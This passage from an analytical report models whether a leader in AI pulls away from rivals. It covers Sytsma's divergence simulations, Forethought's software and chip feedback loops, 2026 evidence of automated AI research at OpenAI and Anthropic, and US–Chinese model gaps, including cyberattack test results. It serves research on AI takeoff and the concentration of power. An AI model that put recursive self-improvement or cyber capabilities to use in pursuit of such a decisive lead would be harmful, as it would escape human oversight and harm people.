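If hardware is plentiful, only the technology and deployment gaps matter for whether the lead survives. Suppose both decay when left alone, at rates $d_x = -\lambda_x$ and $d_z = -\lambda_z$. Once the head start has faded, the technology gap grows if $\beta\Delta z$ is greater than $d_x\Delta x$, which means that $\Delta z/\Delta x$ has to be above $d_x/\beta$. The deployment gap grows if $\rho\Delta x$ is greater than $d_z\Delta z$, so $\Delta z/\Delta x$ has to be below $\rho/d_z$. Both can grow together only if the first limit is lower than the second, or

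$$\beta\rho > d_x d_z$$

The left side is the product of the two cross-feedbacks, and the right side is the product of the two decay rates. When the inequality holds, the gaps approach a fixed ratio at which each keeps the other growing.

Early leads fade in the "scaling wall" case, where AI progress runs into limits, because the product of the feedbacks (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005) is well below the 0.0625 threshold set by the decay rates. If capital adjusts fast, hardware stays plentiful, and the leader starts about 10% ahead in both technology and deployment, then the leader's income is 1.22 times the follower's at first, 1.09 times after five years, and 1.03 times after ten.

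In the "development flywheel" case, decay is nearly as fast, but the feedbacks are much stronger. The product of the feedbacks is 0.81, while the product of the decay rates is 0.04. From the same starting point, both gaps grow by 0.9 − 0.2 = 70% a year, continuously compounded. Because the gaps are logarithms, the income ratio grows faster than exponentially. The leader is about five times as rich after three years and more than 700 times as rich after five.

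An early lead can compound without recursive self-improvement. The leader's technology leaks to the follower throughout, but the leader learns from using its AI faster than the knowledge leaks.

If $\lambda_x$ is positive, the technology gap adds to its own growth, as in an intelligence explosion confined to the leader, and it widens even if deployment contributes nothing.

### How a shortage of hardware can protect the leader

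An economy that expanded its use of AI as fast as the flywheel case requires would run short of chips or electricity. In the model, this shortage occurs when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap. The leader's learning and income then depend on how much AI it can run, so $\Delta h$ replaces $\Delta z$ in the technology and income equations.

One might expect a shortage to help the follower, and it does slow the leader down. But the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more and earn more. With fast capital and a negative $\lambda_x$, the gaps grow if

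$$\beta\mu > d_x(d_h - \mu)$$

where $d_h = -\lambda_h$ is the decay rate of the hardware gap. The flywheel case still diverges, since the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. It diverges much more slowly, with the log gap eventually doubling every four and a half years instead of every year.

Sytsma calls the hardware a "moat" because the poorer follower cannot afford to build enough to overcome the shortage. If one of two equally populous blocs is a hundred times as rich as the other and spends 10% of its income on hardware, it spends ten times the other's entire income. The word can mislead, though, because for any given coefficients, a shortage leaves the leader with a smaller advantage than unlimited hardware would.

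A hardware shortage keeps the gap from growing in the "stable gap" case, in which the leader stays moderately ahead for 20 years. With plentiful hardware, the gap would grow, because the product of the feedbacks (0.08) exceeds the product of the decay rates (0.0225). With a shortage, the two sides of the hardware condition are 0.01 and 0.015, so the gap slowly fades, with a half-life of about 32 years. The gap would grow even with the shortage if the leader's reinvestment coefficient were 0.065 instead of 0.05.

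### Where the rival views fit

The argument for a local takeoff is that better AI speeds up the leader's research more than leaks and imitation speed up the follower's, which corresponds to a positive $\lambda_x$. In the distributed view, $\lambda_x$ is well below zero and the cross-feedbacks are weak, so what one side learns soon reaches the other. Both sides could still double their output every year while the gap between them closed.

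A third possibility is divergence by accumulation, where $\lambda_x$ is negative but deployment and reinvestment are strong enough to outweigh it. Forethought's argument about one country outgrowing the rest partly fits this case, since the leader gains from having a larger economy as well as better AI.

The match is imperfect because the model includes blocs but not individual projects. With a positive $\lambda_x$, a takeoff can therefore be local to one bloc but distributed across the projects inside it. The model also includes the sudden jumps Yudkowsky expects only as part of the initial head start.

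### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values, 500 times for each combination of capital speed (fast or slow) and head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months).

About 20% of the runs converged, whatever the length of the head start, but a longer head start made large gaps more common. In 51% of all runs, the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years. That share ranged from 39% with a three-month head start and slow capital to 62% with a two-year head start and fast capital.

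A hundredfold gap would be about three times as large as the gap between the United States and countries such as Mali or Uganda, which *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) puts at a little over thirtyfold. If two economies started out equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached this gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive $\lambda_x$. Of the other 82, 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware and only two through the development flywheel alone. *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports a median time to reach the gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

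The remaining 28% or so of runs diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap. On average, the leader in these runs was only about 30% richer after 20 years. These runs meet the mathematical condition for a decisive economic advantage, but the advantage hardly seems decisive on any timescale that a government plans for.

Pure flywheels are rare in the results because they run into hardware shortages and turn into reinvestment loops, which is one of the explanations Sytsma gives. Their feedback condition is not hard to meet. If $\lambda_x$ is negative, random draws from Sytsma's ranges satisfy $\beta\rho > d_x d_z$ about 86% of the time.

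### How far the ranges decide the result

These percentages are not probabilities. They are shares of a set of assumptions, and one assumption matters far more than the others.

Sytsma draws $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5% of runs on average. All of those runs diverge, because nothing else in the model can close a technology gap that widens by itself. When hardware is scarce, a little over half of the remaining runs converge, or about 20% of all runs. The reported share of converging runs therefore follows almost directly from the chosen parameter ranges.

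About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive $\lambda_x$, and roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap. About 5% of the other 1,500 or so reached one. Someone who accepted all the other ranges but thought there was only a 10% chance that $\lambda_x$ is positive should expect about 13% of runs to reach a hundredfold gap, instead of 51%.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from estimates of how much AI could speed up software research. Sytsma starts with software efficiency that doubles every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast for the leader. Sytsma also assumes that half of software progress counts towards the model's technology, and guesses that a quarter of the leader's extra progress never reaches the follower. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down.

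This number also measures something different from $\lambda_x$. It is the amount that a constant advantage in research speed would add to the log gap each year, which multiplies the leader's technological advantage by about 1.7. But $\lambda_x$ multiplies the existing log gap. With $\lambda_x$ at 0.50, a leader whose technology is a hundred times as good adds 2.3 to the log gap in a year, which multiplies its advantage by ten, and this factor rises as the gap grows. The top of the range therefore represents a much stronger explosion than the estimate it is based on.

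The lower limit of −0.30, at which the technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve, could be wrong too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a different model of a leader and a follower, in which diffusion alone closes about 10.6% of the gap in AI capability every month, enough to halve it in under seven months. Gan chose this rate to fit a scenario and did not estimate it from data, and the two models measure technology differently. Still, an equivalent $\lambda_x$ would be about −1.28 a year. At that value, even the flywheel case would converge under a hardware shortage, since 0.09 is less than 1.28 × 0.1.

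### What the follower could do

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which weakens learning, reinvestment and the technology term. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets with measures such as technical standards and procurement rules.

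| Share of hundredfold gaps avoided by year 20 | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with self-reinforcing technology | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial, without it | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, with self-reinforcing technology | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, without it | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Denial works well against accumulation but badly against an intelligence explosion, partly because of how strong Sytsma made it. Strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.06, so a $\lambda_x$ of 0.30 drops to 0.24 and the technology gap still widens by itself. A policy that lowered $\lambda_x$ by 0.30 would do much better, though possibly no government has one. The figures without self-reinforcement also come from only about 80 runs.

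Containment has little effect on divergence when hardware is short. It weakens $\rho$ and makes the deployment gap decay faster, but neither $\rho$ nor that decay rate appears in the condition for divergence. Containment affects that condition only by reducing $\beta$ by 5–15%.

Sytsma finds that weak early action tends to work better than strong late action, but offers this as a warning about delay and doesn't recommend any particular policy. When technology reinforces itself, strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it begins early, and the share drops quickly with delay. A late policy fails mostly because the gap is already large and less time remains before year 20, since the model's feedback coefficients don't get stronger as the gap grows. In reality, delay could do more harm than in the model if a richer leader could retaliate or find new suppliers, or less if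 the follower found allies.

### What the equations leave out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. An appendix relaxes this assumption using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of labour can replace another. In an economy with a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour, 10% more AI raises effective labour by 9.9% if substitution is perfect. With an elasticity of 2, the increase is still about 9.1%, which supports Sytsma's view that a decisive economic advantage doesn't require perfect substitution. But the appendix covers only elasticities above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, where people are still essential for some of the work, the same formula gives an increase of about 0.1%, so a lead in deployment would be worth almost nothing.

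The coefficients also stay constant as the gap grows, which matters most for catching up. In Sytsma's equations, the force closing the technology gap is proportional to the log of the ratio of the leader's technology level to the follower's. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares two other possibilities. In the catch-up model of Nelson and Phelps, the force is proportional to that ratio minus one. In a logistic model, it levels off as the gap grows, because technology far ahead of one's own is hard to adopt. If the leader is a hundred times as advanced, the force is 4.6 times the catch-up coefficient under Sytsma's rule, 99 times in the Nelson-Phelps model, and 0.99 times in the logistic model.

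The choice of diffusion assumption can reverse the result. Sytsma notes that if catching up gets easier as the gap grows, a gap that would have grown for ever may instead stop growing at some very large size. With logistic diffusion, a follower can fall behind permanently. Benhabib and Spiegel found that data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favour the logistic version. They identified 27 countries with too little schooling to keep up with American productivity growth, and 22 of them did fall further behind. This is some evidence against assuming that large gaps close by themselves, but those countries averaged less than two years of schooling, so it is weak evidence about a rival with its own AI industry.

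A gap can also stop growing without closing. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026) models a developing country that gets the same boost from AI as the richest economies, but ten years later. In the central scenario, the country's income after 25 years is just over a fifth of what it would have been without the delay, and the ratio then stays constant. Sytsma's equations can produce a permanent, constant gap only if the coefficients are exactly on the boundary between fading and compounding.

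Trade is the other large omission. Both blocs make the same single good, so neither needs anything that only the other produces. *AI Meets Trade*, listed in Harvard Growth Lab's *Working Papers*, finds that countries slow to adopt AI can still gain from cheaper imports made with it. Trade can also pull growth rates together. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, each country specialises in different products, and a country that accumulates capital faster than the others has to lower its export prices. This lowers the return on its investment and raises the return elsewhere. In their data, one extra percentage point of growth from accumulation is associated with a 0.6-point fall in export prices relative to import prices.

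In their model, even a small amount of trade gives every country the same long-run growth rate. That would rule out the permanent divergence that Sytsma finds, at least while trade continued and each country made something distinctive. A leader whose AI and robots could closely copy everything the follower sold would escape most of this effect, because it could make those goods itself instead of paying more to import them.

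## Whether the feedback runs inside one laboratory or through the whole economy

In RAND's simulations, the leader rarely became a hundred times as rich as the follower unless its technological lead grew by itself. The lead could grow this way if one company's AI improved its next AI so quickly that little else mattered. If progress also depends on better chips, new factories and income from customers, many other firms and countries have to take part, and they can demand a share of the gains.

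### Three loops

Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI develops better training methods, data and other techniques, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the kind of research that companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML do, and the better chips make AI more capable. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories, so the number of chips grows too.

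| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to update factories and print chips | 65% alone, 75% with software | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% alone, 90% with the other two | 100,000-fold on Earth, a billion times more with all the Sun's energy |

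The authors call these numbers very rough. They estimated the chances assuming that AI has already taken over the relevant work and that regulation or conflict doesn't get in the way. The trillionfold figure for software is the product of two guesses, that the first human-level AI will need 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses to learn, and that software could improve a further ten millionfold beyond the brain.

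Forethought expects the loops to start in the order shown in the table. AI companies can watch their own researchers work and collect all the training data they need. Chip researchers often learn their skills directly from experienced colleagues, and their experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production also requires advanced robots.

If software alone drove an explosion, whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms, probably in the United States, would control it. Power could end up with one country or even one company. If better chips were also essential, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have some power too. If progress also required many more chips, power would spread to mining, construction and energy companies, and countries that are willing and able to build quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would have a larger role.

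The loops can also follow one another. In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, software very quickly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and chips improve slowly at first. Followers would have time to catch up during the stall. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips, so the leader might never face a stall. In the "gradual" scenario, progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and accelerates only once all three loops are running.

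A supplier's power also depends on how easily its buyers can replace it. ASML is hard to replace, while a company that needs copper can buy it from many mines.

### How much automation makes growth explosive

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these loops in a growth model. It starts from diminishing returns, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In each field, technology $A$ improves according to

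$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R\,A^{1-\beta}$$

where $R$ is research effort and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After technology doubles, a field needs $2^\beta$ times as much research to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

The model uses a $\beta$ of 0.2 for computer hardware, about 1 for AI software and 3.1 for the economy as a whole. So each time technology doubles, maintaining the same rate of progress takes 15% more research in hardware, twice as much in software and almost nine times as much in the wider economy. The number of human researchers can't grow like that for long.

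Automating research helps because better technology then provides more research labour. Suppose AI does 20% of hardware research. When chips become twice as good, the same spending buys twice as much AI labour, and total research effort rises by 15% (a factor of $2^{0.2}$). Hardware needs exactly that much more research to keep improving at the same rate, so growth stays exponential. If AI does more than 20% of the research, growth accelerates.

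Progress in one field also helps the others. Better software and better chips both provide more AI labour for every kind of research, which Davidson and colleagues call the technological feedback loop. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. A simplified version of their condition for explosive growth is

$$\frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{1.5 f_G}{\beta_G} + f_Y > 1$$

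Each $f$ is the share of work that AI does in software research ($S$), hardware research ($H$), research in the rest of the economy ($G$) and ordinary production ($Y$). The first two terms are the technological loop. The last two are the economic loop, in which research elsewhere and automated production raise output, and the extra output pays for more chips. The factor of 1.5 accounts for the added investment that higher productivity attracts in ordinary machines and buildings, which earn about a third of income.

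Putting in the three values of $\beta$ gives the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues report:

| Where AI does an equal share $f$ of the work | Left side of the condition | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | $1.00f$ | 100% |
| Hardware research only | $5.00f$ | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | $6.00f$ | 17% |
| Everywhere | $7.48f$ | 13% |

With software alone, even full automation only raises the left side to 1, which gives exponential growth. A slightly lower $\beta$ would make growth explosive, and a slightly higher one would make it fade.

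In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. Under the simplified condition, software contributes 1, hardware research 0.25, and everything else about 0.07. The small amount of automation outside software pushes the total past the threshold for a singularity.

These low thresholds depend heavily on the value of $\beta$ for hardware. A $\beta$ of 0.2 means that each doubling of research effort has historically led to about five doublings in computation per dollar. Forethought expects fewer doublings when only the thinking part of research increases, and fewer still as chips approach physical limits. If $\beta$ for hardware were 0.5, the threshold for software and hardware together would rise from 17% to 33%, and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 22%.

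### What a model of one economy implies about distribution

The model contains one economy, with no separate companies or countries. Anything it implies about who gets the growth is therefore an inference.

Software alone is only just strong enough to cause an explosion, which suggests that one would involve the chip industry and probably much of the economy. One laboratory would find it harder to keep such growth to itself, but a country with most of the chip industry and the factories could still do so easily.

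The inference is weaker for the six-year simulation, where software supplies about three quarters of the feedback. One company could do all of the software research and buy improved chips from others. It would pay its suppliers, but perhaps not enough for them to grow as fast as it does.

The economic loop can also run through a single company. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that "output" in this kind of model can mean one AI firm's revenue. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which improve the AI. They consider it self-evident that this loop is already under way. A company that earns its money from customers worldwide could still use that money to pull ahead of them.

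Erdil and Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work. Even if it does, an AI company could collect a lot of the resulting income, so their argument doesn't settle who would receive it.

### How strong is the software loop?

Researchers usually describe the software loop by its returns, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. This number equals $1/\beta$, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates, whose central values are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1.

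The differences look small but have enormous effects. Suppose AI has taken over all software research and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. With returns of 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and a trillionfold improvement takes about nine months. With returns of 0.83, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the same improvement takes more than 150 years. (Both figures ignore the time it takes to train new models.)

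Tadepalli argues that a single measure of returns is also too simple, because it implies that enough mediocre researchers are equal to one brilliant researcher. His model has two measures of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per chip on those tasks.

With the number of people and chips fixed, a software explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that people still have to do limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover a growing number of tasks, so each task gets less AI labour.

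Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading companies have been growing by a factor of about 2.4. For capability, he uses the length of task that AI can complete, which the evaluator METR measures. He estimates that each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work, and arrives at returns of 3.45.

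Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from a period before AI did much research. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions is more robust, holding in 80% of simulations.

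Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. They measure AI progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By their estimate, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, but the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, a gain of 9% per point multiplies productivity by 3.3 each year, and a gain of 15% per point multiplies it by 7. So AI could make research far more productive every year and still not sustain acceleration by itself. The 9% is a rough estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and it has been rising. It is also of little help in answering Tadepalli's question of where current trends would eventually lead.

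### Chips for experiments

None of these estimates fully accounts for the chips that researchers need to test ideas. Tadepalli deliberately counts only the chips that run the AI researchers. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs.

If thinking can't replace experiments, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips in one laboratory would wait a long time to use the chips. But if the researchers could choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, the laboratory could make much more progress with the same chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and experimental computing power replace each other, using changes in the relative cost of the two. Their results ranged from no replacement to easy replacement,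 and Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives a little more evidence. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. That suggests AI labour can make up for the loss of some chips, but not that ten times the AI labour could make up for losing 90% of them. The question was also hypothetical.

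A shortage of chips for experiments would reduce the advantage of having the cleverest AI and increase the advantage of having the most chips. Depending on who owns the chips, the shortage might keep the present leader in front or favour a different company.

### Weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti emphasise "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else when machines can't do them. Their argument applies to research as well as the wider economy. An AI that writes perfect code in a second doesn't speed up a project much if a person still needs a month to decide which code is worth writing.

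In Tadepalli's model, how much AI can increase research depends heavily on whether tasks can substitute for one another. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and has unlimited chips. If the other 10% is strictly necessary, total research can rise at most tenfold. With the moderate substitution that Tadepalli assumes, it can rise about 370-fold.

Weak links might also show up within the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use the same amount of computing power. If AI reduces one process's use to almost nothing, the total only halves. The result is a "growth spurt" that stops until AI can improve the other process too.

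The usual reply is that AI will keep taking over the tasks that hold it back. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, and Tadepalli's capability estimate suggests it might. This is a good reply for research inside an AI company, which mostly happens on computers, but it is weaker for the rest of the economy, where the tasks AI hasn't yet taken over may involve buildings, patients or permits.

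Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise output. An explosion in narrow capabilities could put one laboratory far ahead in AI but hardly change the distribution of income, at least until the laboratory found a way to use its lead.

### Too many researchers at once

Even if AI can do every research task, it may not be able to do them all at the same time. In the Epoch AI essay *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two research teams doing the same work produce only one discovery, whereas a second identical factory doubles the output of goods.

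Most growth models let research speed up without limit as researchers are added, which Trammell finds implausible. Today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many joined, because they would have to find an improvement, install it, test it and repeat the process several times. AI research also has steps that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs at once, but they don't necessarily make each run shorter.

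Researchers also need to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine their results. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology" and gives the example of agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project. If these tools improve at least as fast as the amount of research labour grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

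Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, with a fixed time limit, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

Such a limit would make a large lead less valuable. If only 100,000 AI researchers can usefully work on a problem, a company with a million makes progress no faster than a rival with 100,000. The leader would need better researchers, better ways of organising them, or more problems to work on.

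Trammell also describes other ways automation could speed up research. AI researchers can get smarter, and developers may eventually be able to make them more varied than a human team. The AIs also presumably won't leave to start competing companies, which supports Bostrom's argument that an AI project would leak less.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

OpenAI's November report estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In October, success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

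Those rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase could come from changes in which tasks researchers chose. The rates would understate progress if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks suited the agents.

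OpenAI's staff also credited people with all of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Choosing ideas still looks like a weak link, though perhaps not for long, as one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage.

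Researchers' use of AI agents has grown much faster than the capability of the models. By October, each researcher was using 5.7 agent-workdays a day, about 11 times as many as in May. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the capability of OpenAI's best models has risen by 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. The two periods overlap, which would hide some of the acceleration, but 17% is still far below the 11-fold growth in agent use.

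OpenAI cautioned in its earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of activity. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also given its researchers more computing power, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes. The record therefore can't show how much the agents contributed.

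In September, Anthropic published a different measure, estimating that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models. Tadepalli describes an Anthropic study that appears to use the same method. In that study, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks are left to automate.

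If AI freed people from 26% of their work and didn't help with the rest, they could do about 1.35 times as much, which is a speed-up of about 35% rather than 26%. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if chips limit the remaining work.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's attempt to measure the speed-up at Anthropic more directly. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of this acceleration to AI doing AI research. It also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

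This is the best evidence so far that the software loop is having a substantial effect. It includes unreleased models, which a comparison of public models would miss. But AI could double the speed of research once without setting off an explosion, which would require each increase in speed to lead to another.

The sharpest acceleration is in OpenAI's figures for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports each model's loss when predicting the company's own code, and a lower loss means better predictions. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. METR calculated from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

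OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, so the acceleration is not strong evidence that the software loop is taking off. OpenAI adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

The loss also leaves out much of what makes AI useful. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

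Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate how close AI is to taking over research. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Real work is messier than a benchmark with a clear right answer. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of full automation that rely on benchmarks alone, but it isn't a reason to dismiss a measured doubling in the speed of progress at Anthropic.

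These figures all come from AI companies' own research, so they cover only the software loop and leave out research at chip companies. Under the values Davidson and colleagues use, automating a given share of chip research would add five times as much to the feedback as automating the same share of software research.

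## How quickly rivals catch up with the leading AI developers

Faster AI research inside one company leads to a local takeoff only if its rivals stay behind. In November 2026, the three leading American developers were within weeks of one another on a widely used index. Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind theirs.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two time gaps. The backward-looking gap, which all of these figures measure, is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present ability. The forward-looking gap, or clock-time lead, is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability, which researchers have to forecast. If an advance took the leader six months and will take a follower with fewer chips nine months, the measured gap is six months but the clock-time lead is nine.

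### The race at the top

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* put Google's odds of reaching the frontier again at zero. On 3 September, Google's best model ranked tenth on the index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index.

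Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it in November with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place on 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis. Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later. Willison describes a table from Google in which Neon scores 61 and Carbon 60.

No model on the index scored above 60 on 28 October, and Google had one at 61 on 18 November, so Google's backward-looking gap was less than three weeks.

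The same three companies were almost level in January, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Meta wasn't far behind in September, when Artificial Analysis scored its best model at 48 and the leaders at 53.

The race between projects is therefore close, but these companies are all American. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every frontier model since 2023.

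### American and Chinese models

Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Comparisons between open and closed models therefore overlap a good deal with comparisons between Chinese and American ones.

Several groups have estimated the gap. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, runs its own evaluations, some on tests it keeps private. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked at cyberattack skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI also gives a newer estimate for cyber skills in *Open-weight models*.

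| Estimate | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 2 to 3.5 |
| UK AISI, summer 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 |
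| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, and 44% on a private test of translating software between programming languages, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models* finds the same pattern across open models, which are 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

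Epoch AI also uses a generous statistical rule to decide when an open model has caught up. It refits its index many times on resampled data and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of those refits. The open models were also 8 index points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress, since leading models have been gaining about 14 points a year.

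An average score can also hide a large gap in one skill. In July, Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis (2026) placed within three points of the leading public model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found it far behind at cyberattacks. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the American models completed 28.5.

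### Whether the gap is shrinking

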